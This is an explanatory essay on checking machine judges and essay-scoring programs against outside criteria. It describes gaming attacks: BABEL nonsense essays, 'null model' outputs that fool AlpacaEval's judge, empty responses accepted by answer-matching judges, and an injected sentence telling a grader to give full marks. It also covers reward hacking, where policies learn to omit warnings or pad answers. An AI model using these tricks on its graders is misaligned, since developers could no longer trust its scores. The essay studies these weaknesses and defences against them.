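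The judges in Chen and colleagues' study detected 37.9% of removed conditions. If a judge detects the missing ibuprofen warning at that rate and otherwise chooses at random, it will pick the safe answer in 0.379 + 0.621 / 2 = 69% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to many such labels would score the safe answer about 0.8 points higher, so training would still favour the warning.

But suppose the judge prefers the more confident-sounding answer whenever it misses the omission. The safe answer then wins only 38% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.5 points lower. Training on that reward would teach the policy to leave warnings out. The sensitivity is the same in both cases, so the developer also needs to know which answer the judge prefers when it misses the change.

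### From overclaiming to honesty and helpfulness

The 37.9% rate comes from short scientific claims and could be higher or lower for chatbot answers. A judge might lower its grade too little to change its verdict, but that small difference could be enough to pick the right answer in a direct comparison. However, a missing clause is easier to overlook in a page of advice than in one sentence.

Some evidence comes from health advice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a clinician's criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict reversed even less often, in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model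 from 2024. The model that wrote the pairs was just as small, so some pairs may not have differed as intended.

The results on overclaiming probably apply best to honesty, because an honest answer shouldn't sound more certain than the evidence allows. If a judge rarely detects a deleted "may", its labels will do little to stop a policy from overclaiming.

Helpfulness is harder to test, because the same edit can help one reader and harm another. Deleting "ask a pharmacist if you take other medicines" makes an answer worse for someone on blood thinners and slightly better for someone who takes nothing else. If human raters can't agree on whether an edit makes an answer worse, the edit can't be used to test a judge's sensitivity. Chen and colleagues excluded any type of edit on which their three annotators agreed less than 75% of the time, and many edits to helpfulness might fall below that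 threshold.

These experiments also compare judges with the correct verdict, not with human raters doing the same job. Chen and colleagues' annotators saw both versions of a claim together, which makes a deleted word easy to spot, while R compares the verdicts a judge gives to each version separately. People who grade one answer at a time may also miss many deleted warnings. To decide whether a judge can replace human raters, a developer would need to give both the same edited answers under the same conditions and compare their sensitivity at equal invariance.

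## Comparisons with right answers, expert verdicts and later outcomes

Researchers who edit a claim themselves know which version is worse. For most texts nobody knows this, and a bad judge can look good by agreeing with raters who all make the same mistake. Testing specialists therefore look for a criterion, a third measure of the same quality that depends on neither the machine nor the raters. They correlate both the machine's scores and the human scores with it, then compare the results.

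### The students' other writing

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, did this for an early version of e-rater. About 900 prospective graduate students had each written two GRE essays, and two trained readers had marked each one. The students had also handed in two papers from their college courses and reported their grades, their success with various kinds of writing, and anything they had published. These are the correlations with the GRE essay scores:

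| Outside measure | One reader | Two readers | E-rater | One reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course papers, marked by trained essay readers | .31 | .38 | .24 | .33 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | .29 | .34 | .27 | .33 |
| Students' comparison of their writing with their peers' | .24 | .29 | .17 | .25 |
| Success with various kinds of writing | .22 | .26 | .16 | .23 |
| Overall grades | .18 | .20 | .17 | .20 |
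| Success with planning, drafting and revising | .17 | .20 | .13 | .18 |
| Grades in main subject | .12 | .14 | .13 | .15 |
| Course papers, professors' grades | .13 | .16 | .12 | .15 |
| Publications and similar accomplishments | .06 | .07 | .09 | .08 |

E-rater did worse than a single reader on seven of the nine measures and worse than two readers on eight. Five of the differences between e-rater and two readers were statistically significant. Limited training data may partly explain these results, since e-rater had only 101 to 149 training essays per question and ETS normally wanted at least 250.

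All the correlations are low, partly because the outside measures are noisy. Two course papers by the same student correlated at only .40. But noise in an outside measure lowers every correlation in its row by the same proportion, so it doesn't explain why e-rater's correlations are lower.

The human and e-rater totals correlated at .74, enough to pass the .70 rule. That figure alone says surprisingly little about the first row of the table. If M is the machine's score, H the human score and C the criterion, the correlation between M and C can lie anywhere in this range:

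r(M,H) × r(H,C) ± √((1 − r(M,H)²) × (1 − r(H,C)²))

Given correlations of .74 and .38, e-rater's correlation with the course papers could be anywhere from −.34 to .90. E-rater could therefore have tracked the course papers far better than the readers did, or tended to rank them in reverse, and still have agreed with the readers just as closely.

The human readers have their largest lead in the first row, but that comparison is the least independent of the nine. Trained essay readers marked both the GRE essays and the course papers, so anything they overvalue would raise the human correlation. When the criterion was the professors' grades for the same papers, a single reader's lead over e-rater fell from .07 to .01. That drop is a reason to give more weight to the other rows, most of which still favour the readers. It doesn't prove that the readers shared a bias, because professors in different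 courses grade by different standards and differences this small could be chance.

The last column supports using e-rater as a second rater. Adding it to one reader raised all nine correlations, though adding another person instead raised six of them by more.

Whether human or machine scores look better can depend on the criterion. Powers and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which a program scored essays by analysing the meaning of words. Its scores correlated at .81 with a short-answer test on the essay's topic, compared with .70 for human scores. In another study from the same year, on essays by prospective teachers, automated scores correlated slightly less strongly than human scores with a reading test (.39 versus .43) and slightly more strongly with a test of editing and spotting errors (.47 versus .45). A developer can make either scorer look better by trying several criteria and reporting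 only the most favourable one.

### Maths problems with known answers

With checkable tasks there is much less room for argument. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, took 40 model answers to competition maths problems, half of them wrong. They asked 19 undergraduates and three small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, whether each answer was correct. Each student saw only some of the answers. The share of correct verdicts was:

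| What the rater saw | Students | Models, immediate verdict | Models, after brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84% | 55% | 85% |
| Answer and worked explanation | 81% | 85% | 91% |

The 55% is an unfair measure of the models because the researchers deliberately picked answers on which immediate verdicts were right about half the time. That selection probably made the set harder for these models in the other conditions too. Even so, the models matched the students once they could reason, and were ten points ahead when they also saw an explanation. The set had only forty problems, but the best current models are much stronger at mathematics than these three, so a good machine judge should now comfortably beat an ordinary student on this kind of task.

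Because the right answers are known, the study can also test whether agreement with people reflects accuracy. When the models could see the explanation, their accuracy rose from 85% for immediate verdicts to 91% for reasoned ones. Their agreement with the students barely changed, with a kappa of .501 for immediate verdicts and .488 for reasoned ones, so a study measuring only agreement would have missed the improvement.

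A developer who has the right answers can reward correct ones directly, without a judge. Testing a judge against known answers is therefore mainly a way to vet it for similar questions that have no answer key, and a good result may not last. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that had fooled the judges when they saw the answer alone. For one small model, seeing the explanation as well let the judges catch 72% of these before the model's preference training and 60% after it. Training seems to have made the wrong explanations more convincing.

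### Expert verdicts on safety research

There is no answer key for which of two untested research proposals is better, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the verdicts of experienced AI safety researchers as the criterion. The test has 92 pairs of model-written proposals for safety experiments. The best machine judge, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

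Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. At first, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When one researcher felt strongly confident after this discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required that the confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

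Label noise can't easily explain why the models did worse, because the researchers faced the same noisy labels. Even the 60% may overstate the models' skill. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from about 41% to 60%. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the expected scores would be about 40% for the worst and 60% for the best. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill, but the difference is only 11 pairs.

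Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' mistakes to a bias toward proposals that neatly answered the question that prompted them, although the instructions told raters not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs.

The 77% isn't an accuracy rate either, because each label is one researcher's confident opinion. All ten researchers came from two organisations, so they may share tastes that other experts don't. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that the models used few tokens and had no web search. Unlike the models, the researchers could also revise their scores after a discussion.

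Models do much better when they are scored on measured results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts planned experiments on eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, and planners were scored on how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is consistent with the results on safety proposals, because planners could correct a bad guess after seeing the outcome of each experiment, which a judge of untested proposals can't do. But it weakens the argument that models have no sense of what makes a good experiment.

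Carrying out the safety proposals would settle only some of the disputes about them. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and traced 23% of disagreements to different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, which experiments could test. Another 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, which no experimental result would resolve.

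### Waiting for the outcome

Later outcomes need no panel of experts, but they take time and often measure something slightly different from quality. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) ranks research papers by how fast they gather citations. Mahajan and colleagues say this favours efficiency improvements that many researchers can reuse, so an important warning about a rarely used method would probably rank low. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, this criterion rewards predicting what researchers will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly.

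Chatbot advice has outcomes too, such as whether a repair worked or a rash cleared up, but developers rarely learn them. Even when they do, if the user followed the answer a judge preferred, nobody finds out how the other answer would have turned out.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

For matters of taste, the obvious standard is a person's own considered view, but they may not have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that alignment data contains them too, along with preferences people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

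PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings, includes pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. That person probably had no view about the greeting. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have seen the neutrality as balanced one time and evasive the other.

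Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 inconsistent pairs in which the exchange was exactly the same, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected these pairs for being inconsistent, the proportion doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are. Four fifths of the nearly identical pairs got similar scores.

Their headline figure for a second collection, PluriHarms, is too high. They count 36% of 673 pairs of harm ratings as inconsistent, but by their own analysis one prompt was more harmful than the other in 392 of those pairs, so the ratings should have differed. In the other 281 pairs, where the prompts had the same meaning, 17% of the pairs had ratings more than 30 points apart, which is still a lot for a judgment about safety.

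Dropping the least consistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. It may also be an effect of the scale, since someone who gives almost everything a 95 has little room to be inconsistent, and the filter may just favour severe raters. Without an outside criterion for harm, we can't tell whether the flipped verdicts are better or worse than the originals, and the paper leaves open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

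Consistent raters can also measure different things. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still pass every repeat test.

People's ratings of a model also depend on what they expected of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people each used a model after reading a page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The researchers measured how much each person's impression changed with use, and compared this with three possible causes. The coefficients are in standard deviations, for two scales of impression:

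| Possible cause | Usefulness and ease of use | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Model met expectations | .47 | .50 |
| User's confidence grew | .47 | .36 |
| Quality of the finished work | −.01 | .11 |

Neither coefficient for quality was distinguishable from zero. But the quality scores came from a GPT-5 judge, so the paper's evidence against trusting human ratings depends on a model that its researchers had checked against human ratings. The judge correlated with human raters at only about .30, and noise in its scores would make a real effect look smaller. If the scores correlated at .5 with true quality, a real effect of .2 would show up as .1.

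The finding applies best to feedback inside an app, where users know which model they are using. Raters who compare two unlabelled answers see no promotional description of either, although they may recognise a model by its style.

### Two mistaken conclusions

Even where people rate badly, whether a machine judge can replace them depends on the task. In maths, machine judges that could reason did at least as well as the students. On safety proposals, the researchers began with almost no agreement but still predicted the final labels better than any model did.

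A machine judge's consistency doesn't make up for the lack of a criterion. The judge might rate the "Hi there!" greeting 72 every time, but that score still wouldn't reflect anyone's preference. It might do more harm than the human ratings of 10, 50 and 100, because a developer who sees those can tell that something is wrong and drop the item.

Checking a judge against flawed raters is still useful. The GRE readers gave different marks to about a third of the essays, but their scores predicted grades in writing courses slightly better than e-rater's did. The maths students were wrong on nearly a fifth of the answers, but comparing a judge with them would easily show if it was guessing, because it would then match them only half the time. Flawed raters are much less useful for confirming that a judge is excellent, because an excellent judge will disagree with them whenever they are wrong.

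If raters can't reproduce their own verdicts on the same pair more often than chance, validating a machine judge against them is worthless. But then there is also no human judgment for the machine to replace, and the developer shouldn't train on either set of labels.

### Matching the criterion to the label

A developer can often find a suitable criterion by asking what would show that a label was wrong:

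| Kind of label | Suitable criterion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of maths, code or facts | Known answer, or a test of the code | Ignores clarity and usefulness |
| Promise of a plan or piece of advice | What happened afterwards | Slow, and depends partly on luck |
| Professional quality | Experts' verdicts after time and discussion | Experts may share a blind spot |
| Personal taste | The user's own choice, repeated without model names | The user may have no settled view |
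| Acceptability on a moral or political question | Possibly none | Every candidate is another value judgment |

Bavaresco (2025) found that how well models match people varies with the human judges' expertise and the property they are judging, so a model that matches crowdworkers may not match doctors. Many labels also need to be checked against more than one criterion. For an answer about medicines, researchers can check the dose in a reference work, but they have to ask patients whether they understood the explanation.

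Even if a question about values has a right answer, nobody can determine it without relying on someone's judgment. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal, and two answers differ only in that one gives an opinion. A poll, a panel of ethicists or the developer's policy could each supply a verdict on which answer is better, but each verdict would be another judgment of the kind the raters were already making. Choosing between them means taking a position on whose values should count.

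Parts of such a label can still be verified. Experts can check whether each answer describes the law correctly. If the developer has written a rule, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI, careful readers can also check whether the judge applied it as written. Even if a machine did well on both checks, the developer would still have to justify the rule itself.

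## Attempts to get high scores for bad answers

Most of the texts in the studies discussed so far came from people or models that were trying to answer well. But a student applying to graduate school, or a company that wants its chatbot at the top of a public ranking, has a reason to look for answers that score well without being good. Testing specialists use the term "gaming" for producing the features that a scorer rewards without the quality those features are meant to indicate. In an adversarial test, researchers deliberately do this to find out which bad answers get high scores.

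### The invitation to trick e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested ETS's essay-scoring program, e-rater, by inviting people to fool it. Twenty-seven people wrote essays, including students, linguistics professors and ETS writing-assessment specialists. They had a description of e-rater that covered its general approach, its techniques and the cue words it looked for. For each GRE question a writer received, the researchers asked for one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, with an explanation of why.

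Two trained readers marked the 63 essays by the normal GRE criteria, and their average served as the deserved score. The readers knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer had tried to do. Wendler and Bridgeman report how far e-rater departed from the readers' average on the six-point scale:

| Gap in the predicted direction | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
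|---|---|---|
| Three points or more | 3 | 0 |
| Two to three points | 5 | 3 |
| One to one and a half points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| None (prediction failed) | 4 | 14 |

The writers managed to lower a score in 10 of 24 attempts, which is about what guessing would produce, so they had little idea how to do it. They were much better at raising scores. Some of the inflated scores may not reflect any trick, because e-rater tended to give marks near the middle of the scale, so a deliberately poor essay would often get more than it deserved. But the same tendency should have pulled good essays down, and the writers who tried to get good essays marked down mostly failed.

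The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times. In *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), which opposes machine scoring, gives other examples from the study. NCTE says some essays earned a 6 from e-rater by using key phrases from the question while merely agreeing with a passage they were supposed to analyse, and that essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored lower than they deserved.

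The two readers' scores correlated at .82 with each other but at only .42 and .37 with e-rater's. ETS later began flagging essays with repeated text and sending them to human raters.

### BABEL

The writers in that study composed their essays by hand. In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built a program to write them, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." The team worked largely from ETS's published description of e-rater and finished in four weekly meetings. All four scoring engines that the team could access gave BABEL essays high scores.

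Perelman submitted 38 of these generated essays to a practice GRE website that used e-rater. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 scored a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. To reach that length, he generated two essays from the same keywords and alternated their paragraphs. This suggests that length made the difference but doesn't prove it, because he doesn't report how long the other 22 essays were. On the real exam, a person also reads every essay and would be very unlikely to give one of them a 6.

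Bejar and colleagues (2014) at ETS had tested a milder version of the same strategy. They replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a student might after memorising a list. Between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The two results don't conflict, because Bejar and colleagues added a few fancy words to real essays, whereas the other test used essays that contained only fancy wording.

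Other scoring models provide some evidence on the range in between. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports that altering essays by up to 25% with material unrelated to the question didn't lower their scores, and on average raised them.

### A flag for nonsense

ETS responded directly to BABEL by building a detector. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. E-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none of its existing warning flags went off. A newer version of e-rater scored many of them lower, but still much higher than they deserved.

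The researchers then trained a classifier on e-rater's own measurements of BABEL essays and of real essays with similar scores. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays that it hadn't been trained on. This was easy because BABEL's vocabulary is so strange that on one measure its essays didn't overlap with the real ones at all. Avoiding false alarms on honest students' essays was harder. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, the classifier flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. Human raters had given 89 of those a score of 1 or judged them unscorable, and had given the other a 2. A flagged essay goes to a person, so these errors would have done little harm.

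Perelman replies that the detector solves a nonexistent problem, because students can't run BABEL in an exam room. They can still memorise rare words and learn to pad their sentences. A detector for one generator doesn't change what e-rater measures, and e-rater still gives a meaningless essay a 4 unless it is flagged.

Perelman is right about what e-rater measures, and Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They call BABEL an extreme case, expect essays that mix sense with nonsense to be harder to detect, and want e-rater to measure more of what makes writing good. They tried one such measure, the average relatedness of the words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from real ones well on four of the five exam tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the fifth, a summary of two sources. Perelman goes too far in treating flags as public relations. If a person marks every flagged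 essay, a known trick no longer works, whatever score e-rater would have given the essay, though this doesn't protect against tricks that nobody has found yet.

### Answers with no content

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" that gave the same meaningless output to every question in three public rankings of chatbots. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, the null model won 86.5% of the time after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. Without the correction, the null model won 76.9% of the time, so a safeguard against padding raised the score of a short, meaningless answer.

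Outputs that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful ones exploited the layout of the template that presents answers to the judge. The researchers refined them by trial and error, using the judge's responses, without seeing the benchmark's questions. Keeping the exact template secret gave little protection. An output developed on reworded templates still won 92.1% of comparisons when a small Llama 3 model judged it on the original.

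The problem did not show up in the benchmark's figures on human agreement. Llama 3 70B matched the majority of human raters on 68.8% of pairs, slightly more than a single human rater did (65.7%). Yet after a longer search, it rated the null model's output above GPT-4's answers in 91.6% of comparisons.

A year later, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler failure in judges that should have been safer, because they had the correct answer in front of them and only had to decide whether a response matched it. The researchers submitted ten responses without any content, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. They also measured each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses:

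| Judge | Kappa with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | .81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded responses | .91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty openings added | .90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

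GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B have similar figures in the first column, but one accepted more than four times as many empty responses as the other. This difference couldn't show up in the agreement study because all 500 of its responses were genuine attempts to answer. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4% of the empty responses and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%.

The last two rows describe the most successful defence. For the final version, the researchers took the first sentences of 20,000 model answers, which usually announce a solution without giving any of it, and added them to the training data as wrong answers. None of these sentences appeared in the test, so the judge had learned more than a list of sentences to reject. But most of the improvement came before that step, from ordinary training on responses graded by Qwen2.5-72B, even though that model accepted two thirds of the empty responses itself.

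Other defences were less reliable. Having the judge reason step by step in five attempts and taking the majority verdict lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the response and the correct answer, without the question, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended questions, which a judge often needs to see, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

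### Newer attacks and defences

Larger comparisons have found weaknesses in most of the judges they tested. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), the strongest attack combined several methods and had a success rate of 94.55%. According to a review, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the same project compared 15 attacks and seven defences on 12 models. It found that changing only the template of the judge's instructions could shift the judge's resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. It also found that a commercial judging service from Alibaba withstood the usual attacks but not a combination of two, which raised the average mark it gave from about 1.5 to over 6.

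Defences make attacks on machine judges less successful, but many still work. The strongest attack in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) worked 73.8% of the time without defences and 42.1% of the time with all of them switched on. The judges tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old.

Two recent grading studies measured the problem differently and got seemingly conflicting results. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers added a sentence to real exam essays telling the grader to give full marks. Every essay gained at least two points on a 27-point scale, and the average gain was 6.43. The grader's prompt had no protection, and the study counted any gain on an essay that already deserved some marks. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM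 Grading* (2026) tested whether an answer with nothing in it could pass, and its grader rejected over 90% of empty or manipulative answers. A grader might do well on that test and still give a decent essay several marks too many.

### Reading a success rate

One successful attack proves that a judge has a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less, because the next one may work. When Llama 3 8B was the judge, the null model's hand-written output won only 2.9% of comparisons, and a tester who stopped there would have called the judge robust. After the search, the figure was 95.4%. Anyone who reports that a judge resisted attack therefore needs to state how many attempts the attackers made and what they knew about the judge. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Higgins and Heilman tried three simple tricks on three short-answer scorers and concluded that nobody could estimate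 a scorer's weakness from its design alone.

To estimate how many labels an attack will corrupt, a developer has to know how often it will appear as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time but appears in only one answer in 10,000. In a set of 100,000 preference labels, it corrupts nine, while a mild bias towards longer answers that flips one label in 50 corrupts 2,000. An adversarial test can't measure how often an attack will appear in practice, because the researchers put every attack in the test themselves.

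How often such attempts occur depends on who writes the answers and what they stand to gain. A developer whose own models write both answers in a pair has little reason to expect sabotage, unless the answers include text from users or websites. The operator of a public ranking should expect it. When a judge's scores serve as live reward, training can lead a policy to an empty answer that scores well without anyone intending it. Zhao and colleagues discovered their problem this way.

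Some published success rates are also too high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined attacks that try to make chatbots produce harmful text, where a machine judge usually decides whether the attack worked. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless outputs, it will flag at least one of 20 harmless outputs about 88% of the time, even if the attack does nothing. In the paper, correcting for such errors considerably lowered the success rates of several attacks. The null model avoids this problem because its output is worthless by design, so no judge is needed to decide whether it is bad.

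### Human raters under attack

Zheng and colleagues assumed that people would never prefer the null model's output, and didn't test it. That is a safe assumption for gibberish. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), two raters with more than five years' experience in language testing judged damaged essays whose scores the machines had failed to lower. For every kind of damage except vocabulary changes, both raters always said the score should fall, often because they could no longer understand the text. For vocabulary changes, they said so in 78% of cases. Unlike raters in normal marking, though, they had the original beside the damaged version.

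People are worse at noticing subtler manipulation. *GradingAttack* (2026) describes an experiment by Filighera and colleagues, who inserted adjectives and adverbs into students' wrong answers. The additions misled the machine graders, and human graders rarely noticed the tampering, though they may still have recognized that the answers were wrong.

Human raters can notice patterns across many answers, an advantage that pair-by-pair tests don't measure. Perelman cites a 1983 report that readers of placement essays at Brooklyn College found a batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. The readers recognised that the writers had been coached because they saw many essays together, whereas e-rater scores each essay separately. A developer could give a machine judge the same advantage by showing it many answers at once.

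None of these experiments tried as hard to fool people as the null model's designers tried to fool GPT-4. Their search on AlpacaEval ran for 384 rounds on ten questions, which is at least 3,840 judgments. The same search against human raters would take an affordable 128 hours at two minutes per judgment. It would probably find different weaknesses, such as human raters' known preference for longer essays. Without that search, a developer can say that people reject nonsense that some machine judges accept, but not that people are harder to fool in general.

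## How writers and models change when a machine scores them

The way an exam is marked can influence students even if they don't cheat. If long essays get high marks, teachers may set long essays, and students who have never heard of e-rater will learn to write them. Testing specialists call this washback, the effect of a test and its scoring on what people teach, learn and write. In 1993 Alderson and Wall divided the idea into hypotheses, which *A critical review of five language washback studies from 1995-2007* lists. A test might change what teachers teach and how, how fast and how deeply they teach it. It might also change learning in the same ways, as well as people's attitudes to teaching and learning. Evidence for one hypothesis isn't evidence for the rest, since a teacher can rewrite the syllabus without changing how students write.

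Washback, the effect of a test on teaching and learning, can be good. For example, an exam that rewards well-supported arguments gives schools a reason to teach them. Messick's two threats to validity suggest when washback will be bad. If a score leaves out part of the skill it is meant to measure, lessons may leave that part out too. If the score rises with something irrelevant to the skill, students may practise that instead.

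### Effects on students, predicted and measured

Perelman, a critic of machine scoring, expects teachers to make students memorise lists of rare words and inflate their sentences. He notes that the classroom version of e-rater flags any paragraph with fewer than four sentences, so a student who follows its advice will write longer paragraphs whether or not the argument needs them. He also cites a report that Shermis ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early scoring programs and got only 2s and 3s.

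NCTE also expects test designers to set shorter tasks, because programs get worse at scoring as texts get longer. It says exam boards train human raters to score like the programs, for example by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate. If that is right, agreement between people and machines could rise without the machines getting any better.

These incentives and predictions are good reasons to expect washback, but they don't measure it. NCTE cites research on high-stakes writing tests, in which students can't talk over their ideas or revise. But timed exams have this effect even when people mark them. To isolate the effect of the machine, researchers could have many classes prepare for the same exam, tell a random half that a machine will mark it, and compare the teaching and writing in the two groups.

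Even in the best-known case, coaching in memorised text, the link to machine scoring is an inference. The ETS researchers who found that e-rater favoured essays from mainland China offered the coaching schools only as a "possible explanation". Even if memorised passages raised e-rater's scores, that wouldn't show why the schools teach them. People also marked every GRE essay, and memorised passages help anyone who has to write quickly in a second language. The Brooklyn College students who used the identical linking words had been coached for human readers.

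Cahill and colleagues' nonsense detector flagged very few real exam essays, so students had not started to write like BABEL. This counts against the most extreme predictions, but the detector was designed to flag gibberish, not ordinary padding. Students who know that a person will also read their essay have little reason to write gibberish, so the effects could be larger if a machine alone did the marking.

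The evidence for benefits is thin too. According to NCTE's summary, Jones argued in a 1999 study that computer ratings would leave teachers more time for specific comments, but the study was about how teachers would use such ratings if they had them. In 1995 Brock reviewed programs that comment on students' drafts and concluded that they draw attention away from meaning, and that claims about their benefits were "at best controversial and at worst simply untrue". Those programs could comment only on surface features. A current chatbot can also comment on the argument, so Brock's conclusions may no longer apply.

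### Picking the best of 16 answers

A developer can observe the same kind of adaptation much more easily in a language model, because it takes days instead of years and every answer is on record. In the simplest case, which involves no training, a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the machine judge scores highest.

Suppose that the judge's scores and the true quality of the answers both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at .7. Then

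Q = 0.7 × S + e

where Q is the true quality of an answer, S is the judge's score, and e is the part of quality that the score doesn't predict. Whatever the score, e averages zero. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. So the chosen answer has an average score of 1.77 and an average quality of 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24. Choosing at random would give a quality of 0, and a perfect judge would give 1.77.

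The score overstates the quality of the chosen answer by 0.53, and this gap widens as the judge gets more answers to choose from. Quality still rises, so errors of this kind make selection less efficient but not harmful. With 1,000 answers, the average score is 3.24 and the average quality is 2.27. A judge with a correlation of only .5 could also reach a quality of 1.24, but it would need about 90 answers instead of 16.

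### When a higher score means a worse answer

That result depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors almost never happen. Now imagine a judge that measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 is empty and the judge doesn't notice. Say that the quality of an empty answer is −2 and the judge gives it a 6, which is higher than it gives almost any real answer. These are the averages for the chosen answer:

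| Answers to choose from | Noisy judge: score | Noisy judge: quality | Judge with a blind spot: score | Judge with a blind spot: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.83 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 2.84 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 4.99 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 6.00 | −2.00 |

The judge with the blind spot correlates with true quality at .97, compared with .70 for the noisy judge, and it is the better choice for picking from 16 or 100 answers. With 1,000 answers, it picks an empty one 63% of the time. Statisticians call errors like these heavy-tailed, because huge errors occur much more often than they would under a normal distribution. An agreement study could easily miss them, because there is a 61% chance that a sample of 500 ordinary answers would include no empty ones, and the judge would then look perfect.

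Quality can also fall without any freak answers, if selection moves beyond the kind of text that the judge can score accurately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. Suppose that, among answers of 100 to 400 words, longer ones are better because they contain more information. A reward model that learns "longer is better" from these answers will do well in any study that uses similar ones. Training on its scores could then push the policy to write 1,500-word answers, in which the extra length is padding. In other experiments, the researchers had seen trained policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. They relate the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

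### The 2022 curves

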